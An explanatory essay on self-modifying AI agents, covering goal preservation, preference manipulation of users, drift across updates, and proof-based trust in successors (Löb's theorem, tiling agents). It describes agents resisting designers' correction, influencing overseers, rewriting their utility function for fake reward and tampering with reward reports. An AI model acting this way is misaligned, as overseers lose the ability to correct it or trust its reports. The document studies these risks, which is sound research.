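Suppose most of the clinics' patients wanted direct answers when the assistant launched, but after 50 updates most prefer referrals. They may have learned that treating themselves is risky, or the assistant's warnings may have made them anxious. If the warnings caused the change, the assistant has met its users' wishes by changing them. Influence on this scale is plausible. Tomašev and colleagues cite an experiment in which short conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months.

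Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, developed a mathematical framework for this problem. In one example, a system can show a user called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob dislikes them at first and rates the first one at −100, but it turns him into a believer who rates each further one at +100. The best policy depends on which of Bob's ratings the system maximises:

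- If each step counts as Bob rates it at the time, converting him pays off from the third step on, because −100 + 100 + 100 = 100.
- If only his final view counts, it pays to convert him even when there is just one step.
- If only his initial view counts, the system leaves him alone. But if Bob had started as a believer, it would keep him one, even if he later changed his mind.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives of this sort. Each can either reward undesirable influence or make the system so cautious that it often does nothing. One of their own proposals allows influence only if Bob, in every state of mind he could reach, finds the result at least as good as if the system had done nothing. In this example, doing nothing is the only option that meets that condition.

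The numbers alone cannot show whether the influence is bad, because the same numbers could describe a patient who hates exercise until an assistant talks them into it. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) concludes that one has to know why a person's preferences changed. Someone who gives new answers to the same moral questions may be forming a considered view, or may have stopped weighing all the information.

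Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that developers should control an AI's influence on people's preferences. They distinguish short-term wants, practical goals, commitments to being a certain kind of person, and lasting values. A patient may want the comfort of a referral today and still value making their own decisions. A July 2026 version of the paper sets a formal limit by comparing a person's expected preferences under the AI's policy with those under a baseline policy, and capping both the shift in a single step and the total over time. Developers have to choose the baseline, which for an AI teaching assistant might be a human tutor.

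The clinics could estimate such a baseline by giving some patients version 0 throughout and surveying both groups. This would show how much the later versions had changed patients' wishes, but not whether the change was good for them.

### Whether a later version is the same agent

Calling version 50 a version of the clinics' assistant assumes that it is still the same agent. Philosophers know this problem from the ship of Theseus, whose owners replace one plank at a time until none of the originals is left. The usual solution is to choose a criterion, such as continuity of form or function, and apply it from outside. Perrier (2026), in *Deconstructing Superintelligence*, considers a system that can also rewrite the tests that identify it as the same system.

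Perrier represents three things as linear maps on a space of system states: the update U, the apparatus D that distinguishes states, and the system's representation of itself, R. An update preserves a feature Π if UΠ = ΠU, so the order of updating and picking out the feature does not matter. If R is built from D, an update that does not preserve D also does not preserve R, except in special cases where the effects cancel. Perrier concludes that such a system has an identity only relative to something that people treat as fixed.

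The algebra is sound, but applying it to a real agent assumes that the agent's picture of itself behaves like a linear map. The conclusion does match ordinary practice, in which software keeps its identity through version-control records, cryptographic signatures and institutional records, all outside the program. Even with a clear criterion, no method can decide for every program whether a property will persist through all later versions.

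The clinics can compare version 50 with the original goals without settling whether it is still the same agent. That question comes up when they decide what carries over from earlier versions. If the board allowed version 3 to read patients' records, someone has to decide whether version 300 may read them too. The board could avoid the question of identity by granting access to a specific state of the agent and listing the changes that would end that access.

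## Whether an agent keeps its goals through repeated self-modification

Gates, boards and fixed test cases are external checks on an agent. According to an influential argument, a capable agent would do much of this checking itself, because its goals are less likely to be achieved if it stops pursuing them. If that is right, people mainly have to give version 0 the right goals.

### Omohundro's argument

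Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain tendencies unless their designers counteract them. One is a tendency to preserve their goals. His case for it, as he put it in a conference talk published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), has roughly four premises:

1. The agent has a goal and takes the actions that it expects to serve the goal best.
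2. Some available actions change the agent itself, including its goal.
3. The agent can predict that a version with a different goal would act on that different goal.
4. The agent judges the change by the goal it has now.

An agent that judges a change to its goal by its present goal will refuse the change unless it brings some other benefit. Omohundro's example is an agent that loves books. If an arsonist gave it the goal of burning books, it would destroy what it now wants to protect.

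People often doubt the fourth premise because they expect an intelligent agent to notice that its goal is silly. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) describes a hypothetical machine built to make paperclips that considers whether to preserve ecosystems instead. The machine would decide by working out which choice leads to more paperclips. Preserving ecosystems may be the better goal by human standards, but nothing in the machine's design makes it apply those standards.

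Omohundro allowed for some cases in which an agent would change its goal. The goal might refer to the agent's own stored goal, so that only changing what is stored would satisfy it. An agent short of storage might delete parts of its goal that it never expects to need. An agent may also gain from a change that affects how others treat it. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) gives the example of an agent that makes itself always honour contracts so that others will deal with it.

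### Three ways to value a change of goals

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned the argument into mathematics and found that it holds for only one of three kinds of agent. In their model, the agent acts at each step and then receives an observation. A utility function gives each step a value between 0 and 1. The agent maximises the expected discounted total

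u(1) + γ u(2) + γ² u(3) + …

where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, so that later steps count for less. The total can't exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 if γ = 0.9.

Each action has two parts. One affects the world, and the other selects the agent's next policy, the rule that determines what it does after any history of actions and observations. In a variant of the model, the agent instead selects its next utility function, and its later versions follow the best policy for that function. The agent can make any modification at any step, and its utility function gives no reward or penalty for modification itself.

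To compare actions, the agent has to estimate the total that will follow from each. The three kinds of agent do this differently:

- A hedonistic agent scores the future with whatever utility function it will have by then.
- An ignorant agent scores the future with its current utility function, but assumes that its current policy will go on making the choices.
- A realistic agent also uses its current utility function, but predicts later choices from the policy that will actually be in place.

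Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that plays chess through a text interface. Because of a bug, it can type a command that replaces its utility function with one that gives every situation the value 1. To put invented numbers on this, say that each step is worth 0.6 if the agent plays well and 0.1 if it moves at random, as it might once every outcome is equally good. With γ = 0.9, the agents would value the two options as follows:

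| Agent | Keep the goal | Type the command |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | 6 | 1.5 |

The hedonistic agent types the command that replaces its utility function. Everitt and colleagues prove that this is always optimal for such an agent, and the worst outcome they foresee is an agent that cares only about surviving to enjoy its fake success. The ignorant agent is indifferent to typing the command, so it may damage itself by accident. The realistic agent refuses because its future self would lose at chess. If it typed the command, it would get 0.6 from the current move and then 0.1 a step, for a total of 1.5.

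Everitt and colleagues conclude that the option to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the effects of a modification and judges the future by its current utility function. They prove the "if" part for such agents, which they call realistic. They support the "only if" part by showing that two other designs can fail badly, but those two are not the only alternatives.

### From one choice to all later versions

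Everitt and colleagues use induction to extend the result to all later versions, since a single refusal does not determine what they will do. The invariant is that the current version acts as well as possible, as judged by the first version's utility function.

The first version has this property by assumption. Suppose that version t has it too. Its next action includes choosing version t+1, and it could always choose the first version's policy again. Selecting a candidate that would do worse than that policy after some observation would lower the expected total, so it isn't the best action available. Version t therefore doesn't select that candidate, and version t+1 also has the property. This argument holds only if the agent gives every observation some probability. If it gave an observation zero probability, selecting a successor that would act terribly after that observation wouldn't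 lower the total it expects.

The agent always judges successors by its first utility function, unlike a gate that compares each version with the one before. A successor's value includes everything it will do later, including its own choice of successors, so each decision already takes the whole future into account. The agent may still change, for instance by adopting a faster program that behaves almost identically. An earlier theorem by Hibbard established only that some optimal policy does not modify itself, while this theorem covers every optimal policy, however the agent breaks ties.

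The guarantee covers only histories that the agent's own actions can produce. A later version may behave badly in a situation that its predecessors would never have reached, so testers who start it halfway through another agent's records may see behaviour that the theorem does not rule out. The theorem also does not prevent the chess agent from tampering with the chess program so that it reports wins, because that would change what the agent observes without changing its utility function.

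Everitt and colleagues acknowledge a more serious limitation: realistic agents will resist correction by their designers. If the clinics' assistant had version 0's instructions as its utility function, it would have reason to resist the medical board's later rule on medicines for children. Everitt and colleagues add that an agent meant to learn its values over time may modify itself to stop learning if its designers implement the learning as changes to the utility function. *The Veto Variable* (2026) goes further and argues that an agent can have an incentive to influence the people who set and enforce its goals, as it would any other part of its environment.

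### How small errors of choice can grow

The induction requires every version to choose perfectly. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) studied slightly imperfect agents and found that the outcome depends on the kind of imperfection.

Some agents have bounded optimisation, meaning that they don't always find the best action. Tětek and colleagues call an agent an ε-optimiser if its expected total utility is at most ε below the best possible. Other agents have bounded knowledge, meaning that they choose perfectly but with a slightly wrong utility function, slightly wrong beliefs about the world, or a discount factor that is too low.

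For an ε-optimiser that can modify itself, the relevant loss is the shortfall in expected utility from step t onwards, compared with going back to the original policy at that point. Tětek and colleagues prove that the average loss is at most

min( ε / γ^(t−1), 1 / (1 − γ) )

In the proof, discounting reduces a loss of δ that starts at step t to γ^(t−1) × δ at step 1. The agent's loss is at most ε when discounted to step 1, so δ can be as large as ε / γ^(t−1). That limit grows exponentially with t until it reaches the maximum possible loss.

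With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the agent starts within 1% of the maximum total of 10. The table compares it with an agent that chooses perfectly but whose utility function is wrong by up to 0.01 at each step:

| Step | Largest average loss, imperfect choice | Largest loss, wrong utility function |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 11 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 21 | 0.82 | 0.20 |
| 31 | 2.36 | 0.20 |
| 41 | 6.77 | 0.20 |
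| 45 onwards | 10.00 | 0.20 |

Tětek and colleagues also construct an agent that comes close to this limit. With these numbers, its first 44 versions do everything right and all later versions do everything wrong. Measured from step 1, the loss is only 0.097, which is within the allowed error, but anyone still relying on the agent at step 45 loses everything. An agent that could not modify itself, and whose policy was within 0.1 of the best in every situation, would still be within 0.1 of the best at step 45.

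A higher discount factor delays the problem. If γ = 0.99 and the agent again starts within 1% of the maximum, total failure becomes possible at step 460. The bound also limits only the average loss across possible outcomes. In the γ = 0.9 case, suppose an alarm has a 1% chance of sounding at the first step. The agent could adopt a successor that does everything wrong after an alarm, because the expected loss is only 0.09, even though the loss if the alarm sounds is 9 out of 10.

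Imperfect knowledge doesn't get worse in this way, because the agent applies the same slightly wrong standard at every step and rejects successors that would do worse by it. For the wrong utility function, the limit is 2ε/(1 − γ) at every step, where ε is now the error per step. This limit can still be high. If the agent's probabilities for the next observation are off by up to one percentage point, the limit is 1.65 in this example. The error doesn't shrink either, since the agent protects its mistaken utility function as carefully as it would a correct one.

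Tětek and colleagues describe worst cases and do not claim that every imperfect agent will decline like this. They assume that nobody corrects the agent along the way. They also point out that the decline matters only if people care about the distant future more than the agent's discounting implies. That seems likely where designers added discounting only to make the calculations manageable. An agent that knew it was imperfect might hesitate to modify itself, but its reasoning about that imperfection would be subject to the same errors.

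### Gandhi and the pills

Scott Alexander's *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012) uses a thought experiment to show another way a series of acceptable changes can end badly. Someone offers Gandhi $1 million to take a pill that would turn him into a murderer. He refuses because he doesn't want people to die, as Omohundro's argument predicts. He is then offered $1 million to take a pill that would make him only 1% less reluctant to kill. He accepts, because he would still be very peaceful with 99% of his reluctance and could save lives by giving the money to charity.

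Gandhi is then offered another pill. Suppose that every version of Gandhi is willing to become up to five percentage points more murderous than he is now, but no more. The original Gandhi plans to stop at 95% Gandhi. But by the sixth pill, the man deciding is already 95% Gandhi. He cares a little less about pacifism and is willing to go down to 90%. At 90% he is willing to go down to 85%, and after 100 pills he has no reluctance left. Each version approves of the next few pills by his own values, though the original Gandhi would have rejected the result.

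The story doesn't refute the theorem of Everitt and colleagues, because a realistic agent in Gandhi's place would behave differently. Before the first pill, it would predict that its successors would keep accepting the offers, and it would judge the whole series by its present values. It would refuse the first pill unless it could stop them. The original Gandhi mistakenly assumes that 95% Gandhi will keep to his plan, much as the ignorant agent mistakenly expects its current policy to make all the later choices. The foresight premise therefore requires an agent to predict both how its successor will treat other people and how the successor will want to change itself.

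*Schelling Shifts During AI Self-Modification* (2018) describes a failure it calls a Schelling shift, in which an agent doesn't anticipate that changing a parameter will make its next version more willing to change it further. In the essay's example, the parameter is how strictly the agent keeps to a constraint. The first version is sure that 95% of the original strictness is safe, so it lowers strictness to that level and no further. The second version applies the same rule to its own level, which lowers strictness to 90.25% of the original. If this continues, strictness falls below half its original level after 14 rounds and below a tenth after 45.

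The essay argues that such shifts are hard to predict, because an agent would have to foresee the preferences of a more intelligent version of itself. Forbidding two successive changes to the same parameter would not be enough, since the effect might appear ten versions later. Testers could also miss a shift if the agent's behaviour changed only in unusual circumstances or once it became more capable. Predicting what a more intelligent successor will do, and proving that it can be trusted, is a separate problem with its own literature.

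The essay's examples are all imaginary, and readers disagreed about how much they prove. One replied that almost any AI would already have an incentive to keep its values stable. He made an exception for an AI that starts well below human level and improves by modifying itself, which describes the self-updating agents of 2026 better than those of 2018. Another reader objected that some changes in values are improvements, as when an agent gives up a value that conflicts with its others. Gandhi's case is different because he takes the pills for money, not because he has found a fault in his pacifism.

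### Committing to a stopping point

Refusing the first pill keeps Gandhi safe, but he gives up money he could have had at almost no risk. Alexander's solution is a "Schelling fence", a possibly arbitrary line that the agent commits in advance to defend. Gandhi could swear to take only five pills. If he did not trust his oath, he could give his most valuable possessions to a friend, with instructions to destroy them if he took a sixth. He would then collect $5 million and stop at 95%.

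An oath is a weak safeguard because 95% Gandhi has to keep it, and he would rather set his own fence at 90%. He may still keep it if the pills reduce only his reluctance to kill, but if they also reduce his respect for oaths, he will feel less bound by it when he needs it. The possessions are a better safeguard because a friend who has taken no pills controls them. But another 50 pills would earn Gandhi $50 million, and by then he may care less about the possessions than about the money.

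A limit is easier to keep if it stands out from nearby alternatives. Alexander describes someone playing a computer game who wants to be in bed by midnight. At midnight, ten more minutes seem worth it, and at 12:10 they will again. The player can stop by treating the choice as one between stopping at midnight and playing all night. Midnight works as a limit because it is a round number, whereas there is no more reason to stop at 12:10 than at 12:20. By the same reasoning, a self-modifying agent can probably keep the rule "never edit the safety rules" more easily than "weaken them by at most 5%".

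A self-modifying agent can't rely on a promise to keep its goals if the promise is stored in a file it can edit. It needs a safeguard outside its control, such as a check that compares every proposed version with the original before allowing the update.

### Systems without an explicit utility function

Current agents don't consult a written utility function before they modify themselves. Omohundro expected the goals of early systems to be implicit in their code, and argued that these systems would make their goals explicit to protect them. He relied on a theorem from economics that an agent whose choices don't fit any utility function can lose resources without gaining anything. For example, an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis may travel in circles forever. This gives an agent a reason to become consistent, but it doesn't show that training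 produces consistent agents.

Being able to describe a trained system as maximising something is also weak evidence that it will protect its goal. Everitt and colleagues observe that, in the ordinary setting without self-modification, every policy is optimal for some utility function, namely one that assigns maximum utility to whatever the policy does. The description therefore fits a stable agent and an erratic one equally well. To predict that an agent will protect its goal, we need to know that it uses the goal to compare possible successors.

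Even if an agent has a real goal, it may have others too. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), which examines the related argument that AI systems will resist being switched off, points out that an action can serve one of an agent's goals without serving the whole set. The same applies to preserving a goal. An assistant that wants both to answer patients directly and to follow the medical board might accept a change to the first goal for the sake of the second.

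Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent knows the consequences of every self-modification, and they name relaxing this assumption as an important next step. The assumption holds only in part. An agent that edits its own prompt can reason about what the edit will do. The Darwin Gödel Machine also tests each new version on benchmark tasks, but these tests measure the version's current performance, not which changes it will later try to make.

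When training changes an agent's weights, the agent often has no choice, because a training algorithm applies the update regardless of what the current version would prefer. Everitt and colleagues do not count ordinary reinforcement learning as self-modification, because they treat the learning rule as part of the single policy the agent follows. Their theorem therefore doesn't show that a language model's goals survive further training. There may also be no agent whose goals could change. Eric Drexler, as reported by Everitt, Lea and Hutter, argues that AI tools could increasingly automate AI research without any part of the process being an agent that plans towards a goal.

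Experiments on written goals give mixed results. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (Stroganov, 2026), six language models from 2024 and 2025 repeatedly rewrote their own system prompts, the standing instructions that a model reads before a conversation. They started from an empty prompt and could stop at any time. Over 54 runs, the two Claude models always declared that they had finished, while GPT-4o did so in only 11% of its runs. One GPT-4o run, which Stroganov extended by hand, reached version 101. Honesty, clarity and curiosity recurred in the prompts of all six models and remained through long series of revisions, although the wording kept changing.

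The experiment measured the content of the prompts, not how the models behaved. The same model, with unchanged weights, wrote every version, so the values may have persisted because the model wrote them afresh each time rather than because each version protected the goals of the one before.

In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026) gave coding agents short value statements, such as a preference for bold changes or for caution, and had them improve programs over 15 rounds. In the main experiment, the software restored the original statement before each round. Across six tasks, agents told to be open to change scored above agents given no values, and agents told to conserve scored below them. When the agents could revise their own values, these differences narrowed, with the best-performing values producing worse results than before and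 the worst-performing ones producing better results.

Scores are indirect evidence about values, but the narrowing suggests that the agents did not simply protect what they had been given. A written goal may drift towards whatever the underlying model already favours, which would explain both experiments. If so, the stability comes from the fixed weights and offers little reassurance about agents whose updates also change the weights.

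## Proving that a chain of successors can be trusted

The theorem of Everitt and colleagues covers agents that know how each possible successor would behave. An agent that builds a more capable successor usually lacks this knowledge, since it would have little need of the successor if it could work out every choice in advance. The agent might still prove something general, such as that the successor will never take an unsafe action. The difficulty is finding a kind of proof that also works for every later successor.

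### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile. One part of the program deals with the outside world and another searches for proofs. The search starts from axioms that describe the hardware, the program's own initial code, whatever the designers know about the environment, and a utility function u, such as expected total reward. It produces candidate rewrites and proofs until a proof establishes that

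u(rewrite now) > u(keep running the current code)

The machine then carries out the rewrite, which may replace any of its code, including the proof searcher.

In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the environment gives a reward whenever the program presses a lever, and the initial program begins with a long set-up phase. A short proof can show that the program would get more total reward by dropping the set-up phase and starting to press the lever. The proof only has to show which total is larger, without calculating either one.

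A machine that keeps its current code also keeps searching, and might find a better rewrite later. The right-hand side of the inequality includes the value of that possibility, so the proof shows that rewriting now is better than waiting for any alternative the search might produce. Schmidhuber calls such a rewrite globally optimal, assuming the axioms are consistent. He adds that the proof also accounts for all later self-modifications that the rewrite affects, so the machine doesn't need a second checker to check the first.

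The machine has to ignore improvements that it cannot prove beneficial. It also has difficulty evaluating a rewrite that would install a program that keeps rewriting itself, because it has to reason about later rewrites that do not exist yet. It may have no information about them except that the new program will have proved them beneficial, and it is not obvious that the machine can conclude from this that they will be beneficial.

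### Agents that approve their own kind

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this problem in a draft paper, which Yudkowsky announced in 2013 in the post *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. An agent "tiles" if its rule for approving successors accepts a successor with the same rule and goal. That successor can accept another like itself, and so on without end, as identical tiles can cover a floor of any size.

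Yudkowsky wanted proofs because small risks add up over a long series of updates. If each update has an independent 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe in 1,000 updates is 63%. Proofs don't add a new risk at each step, because if the axioms are true, everything that follows from them is true, however long the series is. He wanted proofs only for certain changes, such as those to code that represents the agent's goals, and mainly for the early stages of self-modification, when the changes take place inside a predictable computer chip.

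### What a theory can prove about its own proofs

A formal theory consists of axioms and rules of inference. A proof is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a rule, so a computer can check it line by line. Peano arithmetic is the standard theory of the whole numbers. Below, T stands for Peano arithmetic or a stronger theory whose axioms a computer can list.

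Proofs are pieces of text, and text can stand for numbers, as it does in any computer. "There is a proof of φ in T" is therefore a statement about numbers, which T itself can express. Logicians write it □φ. Three facts about it matter here:

- If T proves φ, then T also proves □φ, because checking a proof is a calculation that T can reproduce.
- T proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ), because anyone with proofs of φ → ψ and of φ can join them into a proof of ψ.
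- T proves □φ → □□φ, which is the first fact established inside T.

By Löb's theorem (1955), T proves □φ → φ only if it already proves φ. A consistent T therefore cannot prove □φ → φ for every φ, although it would be convenient if T could prove in this way that whatever it proves is true.

The derivation uses a sentence L that refers to itself. For any φ, Gödel's methods yield an L for which T proves L ↔ (□L → φ). In words, L amounts to "if T proves this sentence, then φ". Now suppose that T proves □φ → φ. Then T also proves each of these lines:

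1. L → (□L → φ), from the definition of L.
2. □L → □(□L → φ), from line 1 and the first two facts.
3. □L → (□□L → □φ), from line 2 and the second fact.
4. □L → □□L, the third fact.
5. □L → □φ, from lines 3 and 4.
6. □L → φ, from line 5 and the supposition □φ → φ.
7. L, because line 6 is exactly what L amounts to.
8. □L, from line 7 and the first fact.
9. φ, from lines 6 and 8.

*Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case in which φ is a contradiction such as 0 = 1. For this φ, □φ → φ means that T is consistent, so a theory that proves its own consistency also proves that 0 = 1.

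### The Löbian obstacle

Suppose the coding agent that maintains a company's payment software takes an action only after proving in T that the action is safe. Call this version A. It is considering a faster version, B, which follows the same rule and looks for its proofs in the same theory. A reads B's code and tries to reason as follows:

1. If B takes action b, then T proves that b is safe.
2. If T proves that b is safe, then b is safe.
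3. Therefore, if B takes action b, then b is safe.

A can prove line 1 from the code. Line 2 has the form □φ → φ, so by Löb's theorem A can prove it for a given action only if A can prove directly that this action is safe. But A needs line 2 for every action that B might take.

If T proved line 2 for every action, A's rule would allow disastrous actions. For example, T would prove line 2 for the action "delete the customer database". By Löb's theorem, T would then prove that deleting the database is safe, so A's rule would allow the deletion.

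This problem is called the Löbian obstacle. B's rule is exactly as good as A's, and an outsider who trusts proofs in T can see that B is safe, but A cannot reach that conclusion by the only method it is allowed to use. A could check B's actions one at a time, but then B would save it little work.

Limiting the length of proofs does not remove the problem. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) proves a version of Löb's theorem for programs that search only for proofs up to a length k. Roughly, if a theory can prove, for all large k, that a statement is true whenever it has a proof within that length, then the statement has such a proof once k is large enough. The same mathematics blocks trust between A and B, but the paper uses it to show that two copies of a program that read each other's code can cooperate, because each proves that the other will.

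A designer might instead give up one of the assumptions behind the theorem. Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, identifies four that together produce it: the self-referential sentence and a counterpart of each of the three facts above. He shows that standard logics of knowledge and belief satisfy all four, and proposes two logics that avoid the theorem. Someone writing a model of belief could use this approach, but it doesn't help an agent that relies on ordinary proofs in arithmetic, because the four assumptions are established facts in that setting.

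### A chain of weaker theories

A theory can vouch for a weaker one. Let T(0) be Peano arithmetic, and let T(n+1) be T(n) with an extra axiom for every statement φ, including statements about an unspecified number: "if T(n) proves φ, then φ". Version 0 could work in T(3) and approve a successor that works in T(2):

| Version | Acts on proofs in | Can approve a successor that acts on proofs in |
|---|---|---|
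| 0 | T(3) | T(2), T(1) or T(0) |
| 1 | T(2) | T(1) or T(0) |
| 2 | T(1) | T(0) |
| 3 | T(0) | none of these theories |

Version 3 can go on working, but it cannot approve another version like itself. If version 0 had started in T(1000), this would have happened at version 1,000.

Starting from an infinite level does not help either. Let T(ω) contain the axioms of every T(n). An agent that works in T(ω) can approve a successor that works in T(n) for any n, but it has to pick a particular n, and then only n further steps remain. The symbol ω stands for the smallest infinite ordinal, and starting from a larger ordinal does not help, because every descending sequence of ordinals comes to an end.

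Later versions also become worse at mathematics, so a chain meant to produce better agents would weaken their reasoning at each step. For example, in the hydra game, a player cuts heads off a monster that grows new ones. Peano arithmetic proves for each particular height of monster that the player always wins in the end, but it does not prove this for all heights at once, whereas T(1) does.

The direction can also be reversed, so that each theory proves that the next, stronger one is sound. The simplest version fails because all the theories in the chain are built the same way. Raising every index by one turns a proof in the first theory into a proof in the second. The first theory can prove this, and since it also proves that the second is sound, it proves that it is sound itself. By Löb's theorem, it then proves everything, including 0 = 1.

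### Two repairs and their costs

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's first repair puts a condition on each upward step. Theory number n implies that theory number n + 1 is sound, provided that n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZF, the standard theory of sets. If ZF is consistent, the condition holds for every n, and a computer can confirm it for any given n. Peano arithmetic cannot prove it for all n at once, because that would amount to proving ZF consistent. The chain therefore never ends, but no theory in it can raise all the indices at once and prove its own soundness.

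The drawback is that the first theory proves a false theorem. It proves that if the condition held for every n, the old argument would yield a contradiction. It therefore proves that the condition fails for some n, which means that ZF is inconsistent. Mathematicians have good reason to think that ZF is consistent, and few people would want to rely on an agent whose reasoning has this flaw.

Designs like this also suffer from the "procrastination paradox". Suppose the goal is that some version eventually presses a button. Version 0 can prove that version 1 will act only if it has a proof that the button gets pressed. Version 0 trusts such proofs, so it leaves the button to version 1, which leaves it to version 2 for the same reason. No version ever presses the button, though each had a proof that it would be pressed. Inspecting any single update would not reveal this failure of liveness.

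Their second repair, called parametric polymorphism, lets every version use the same theory. The theory has an extra symbol κ for a whole number whose value it leaves open, and an extra axiom:

if κ > 0 and the theory proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1)

The agent acts only after proving that an action is safe for the next κ steps. Version 0 knows that version 1 will act only on such a proof, and the axiom lets it conclude that version 1's actions are safe for κ − 1 steps. Version 0 can check its own step directly, which brings the total to κ. It therefore approves version 1, which can approve version 2 by the same argument.

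If the underlying arithmetic is true, induction on κ shows that the theory is consistent. When κ is 0, the new axiom requires nothing. If the theory is true when κ is 7, everything it proves is true when κ is 7, which is what the axiom requires when κ is 8. The same step works for every number, so someone reasoning outside the theory can read "safe for κ steps" as safe for a million steps, or for any other number.

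The agent cannot read it that way, and it is unclear what κ would mean to an agent making a decision. Readers of a 2014 post extending the idea, *tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism*, argued over whether the chain would end once some version discovered that κ was too small. One commenter answered that an agent of this type never discovers anything about κ and can always tile.

The mathematician Nik Weaver replied to the draft in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013). He proposed that trust becomes manageable if the successor is only allowed to think, while the first agent keeps control of action. A machine that edits itself might then be unable to change some parts of its code. Weaver's solution gives up free self-modification, but it needs neither a false theorem nor an unexplained number.

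### Trusting what one cannot predict

An agent must be able to trust a successor without knowing in advance what it will do. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff named this requirement the Vingean principle, after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, and reasoning about a successor in this way is called "Vingean reflection". A programmer reasons this way when she expects her chess program to beat her but can't predict its moves. In the example of A and B, line 1 is Vingean because it covers any action B might take and follows from how B's code works.

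Proofs also work when the proposer is untrustworthy. If the gate checks every proof, a proposer can withhold a good update but cannot get a bad one accepted, because a valid proof stays valid whatever else turns out to be true.

A gate that relies on probabilities, however, can be misled by what a proposer leaves out. Suppose the gate accepts any bet with an expected value of at least $20, and a proposer offers one that pays $50 if a coin lands heads and $10 if it lands tails. The expected value is $30, so the gate accepts. If the proposer has already seen the coin land tails and doesn't say so, the gate has accepted a bet worth only $10, even though the proposer said nothing false. Real agents nearly always act under uncertainty, and the 2013 announcement described finding a decision rule for self-modifying probabilistic agents as an open problem.

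### Expected utility in place of proof

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) takes a new approach, using agents that maximise expected utility. It builds on Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem does not carry over to probabilistic reasoning. In the paper, one agent trusts another if, given the chance, it would not prefer to modify the other. A set of properties tiles if earlier versions of the agent trust later ones in this sense. The definition depends on which modifications are available, and it does not require the properties to be good.

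In this model, an agent has a policy that fixes an action for every observation, with memory counted as part of the observation. Some actions also rewrite entries in the policy. For each of these, there is another action that looks the same from outside but rewrites nothing, such as a robot pretending to solder its own circuits.

The agents follow updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. A UDT agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before it knew which situation it would face. The usual example is a bet with a perfect predictor who tosses a fair coin. On heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. On tails, the predictor gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. A policy of paying is worth $45 on average. An agent that updates on seeing heads will refuse, because paying would now only lose it $10. Before the toss, that agent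 would have wanted to rewrite itself into one that pays, so its decision rule does not tile. A UDT agent already pays, so it has no reason to make that change.

Their first theorem concerns UDT 1.1, which chooses its whole policy at once. The theorem assumes that the environment is fair, meaning that utility depends only on the agent's outward behaviour and not on how the agent produces it. Every self-modifying policy then has a counterpart that behaves identically without self-modification and has the same expected utility, so UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers to modify itself, though it may be indifferent.

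Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because no version has to trust another. A single calculation determines every future action. No realistic agent could perform such a calculation, and it violates the Vingean principle.

UDT 1.0 chooses one action at a time, without knowing what it will choose elsewhere, so it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose someone asks an agent twice to press a red or a green button, and erases its memory of the first choice before the second. The agent gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. On the second occasion, if the agent thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that it pressed red before, pressing red has the higher expected value. The agent would do better to rewrite itself as one that always presses green.

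A theorem about UDT 1.0 therefore has to exclude such traps. The second theorem assumes that if a policy is at least as good as the agent's own, each of that policy's actions also looks at least as good to the agent. Demski and colleagues call this assumption unjustifiable, because the agent then trusts itself only by assuming that its decisions are good.

Their third theorem requires more reasoning from the agent. It has five assumptions:

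- **Fairness:** a self-modifying action is worth the same as its harmless twin would be if the agent were going to take the forced action anyway.
- **Limited self-modification:** each modification changes the response to one other observation and cannot force a further modification.
- **Knowledge of the decision procedure:** the agent is certain that its other choices follow UDT 1.0, though it need not know which actions result.
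- **Coordination:** the action that looks best for the other observation is also the best one to combine with the agent's best present action.
- **Faith in maximisation:** the agent expects its other self, by maximising, to do at least as well as the best specific pair of actions it can evaluate now.

The proof compares modifying the agent with leaving it unchanged. Fairness implies that a modification is worth the same as its twin combined with the forced action, and that pair is worth no more than the best pair of actions. The faith assumption implies that the best pair is worth no more than a good present action followed by whatever maximisation selects. The coordination and knowledge assumptions imply that this is what will happen without any modification. The agent therefore never strictly prefers to modify itself, and it reaches this result without predicting its later actions.

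The argument depends heavily on two of the assumptions. Demski and colleagues compare the faith assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move, and they think it almost violates the Vingean principle. The limit on modification is a bigger problem for long series of updates, because it excludes modifications that force further ones. They think the limit can be weakened a good deal, but expect some form of it to remain for agents that learn. An agent cannot learn from experience whether a permanent change to itself was good, because it will never have seen all the consequences.

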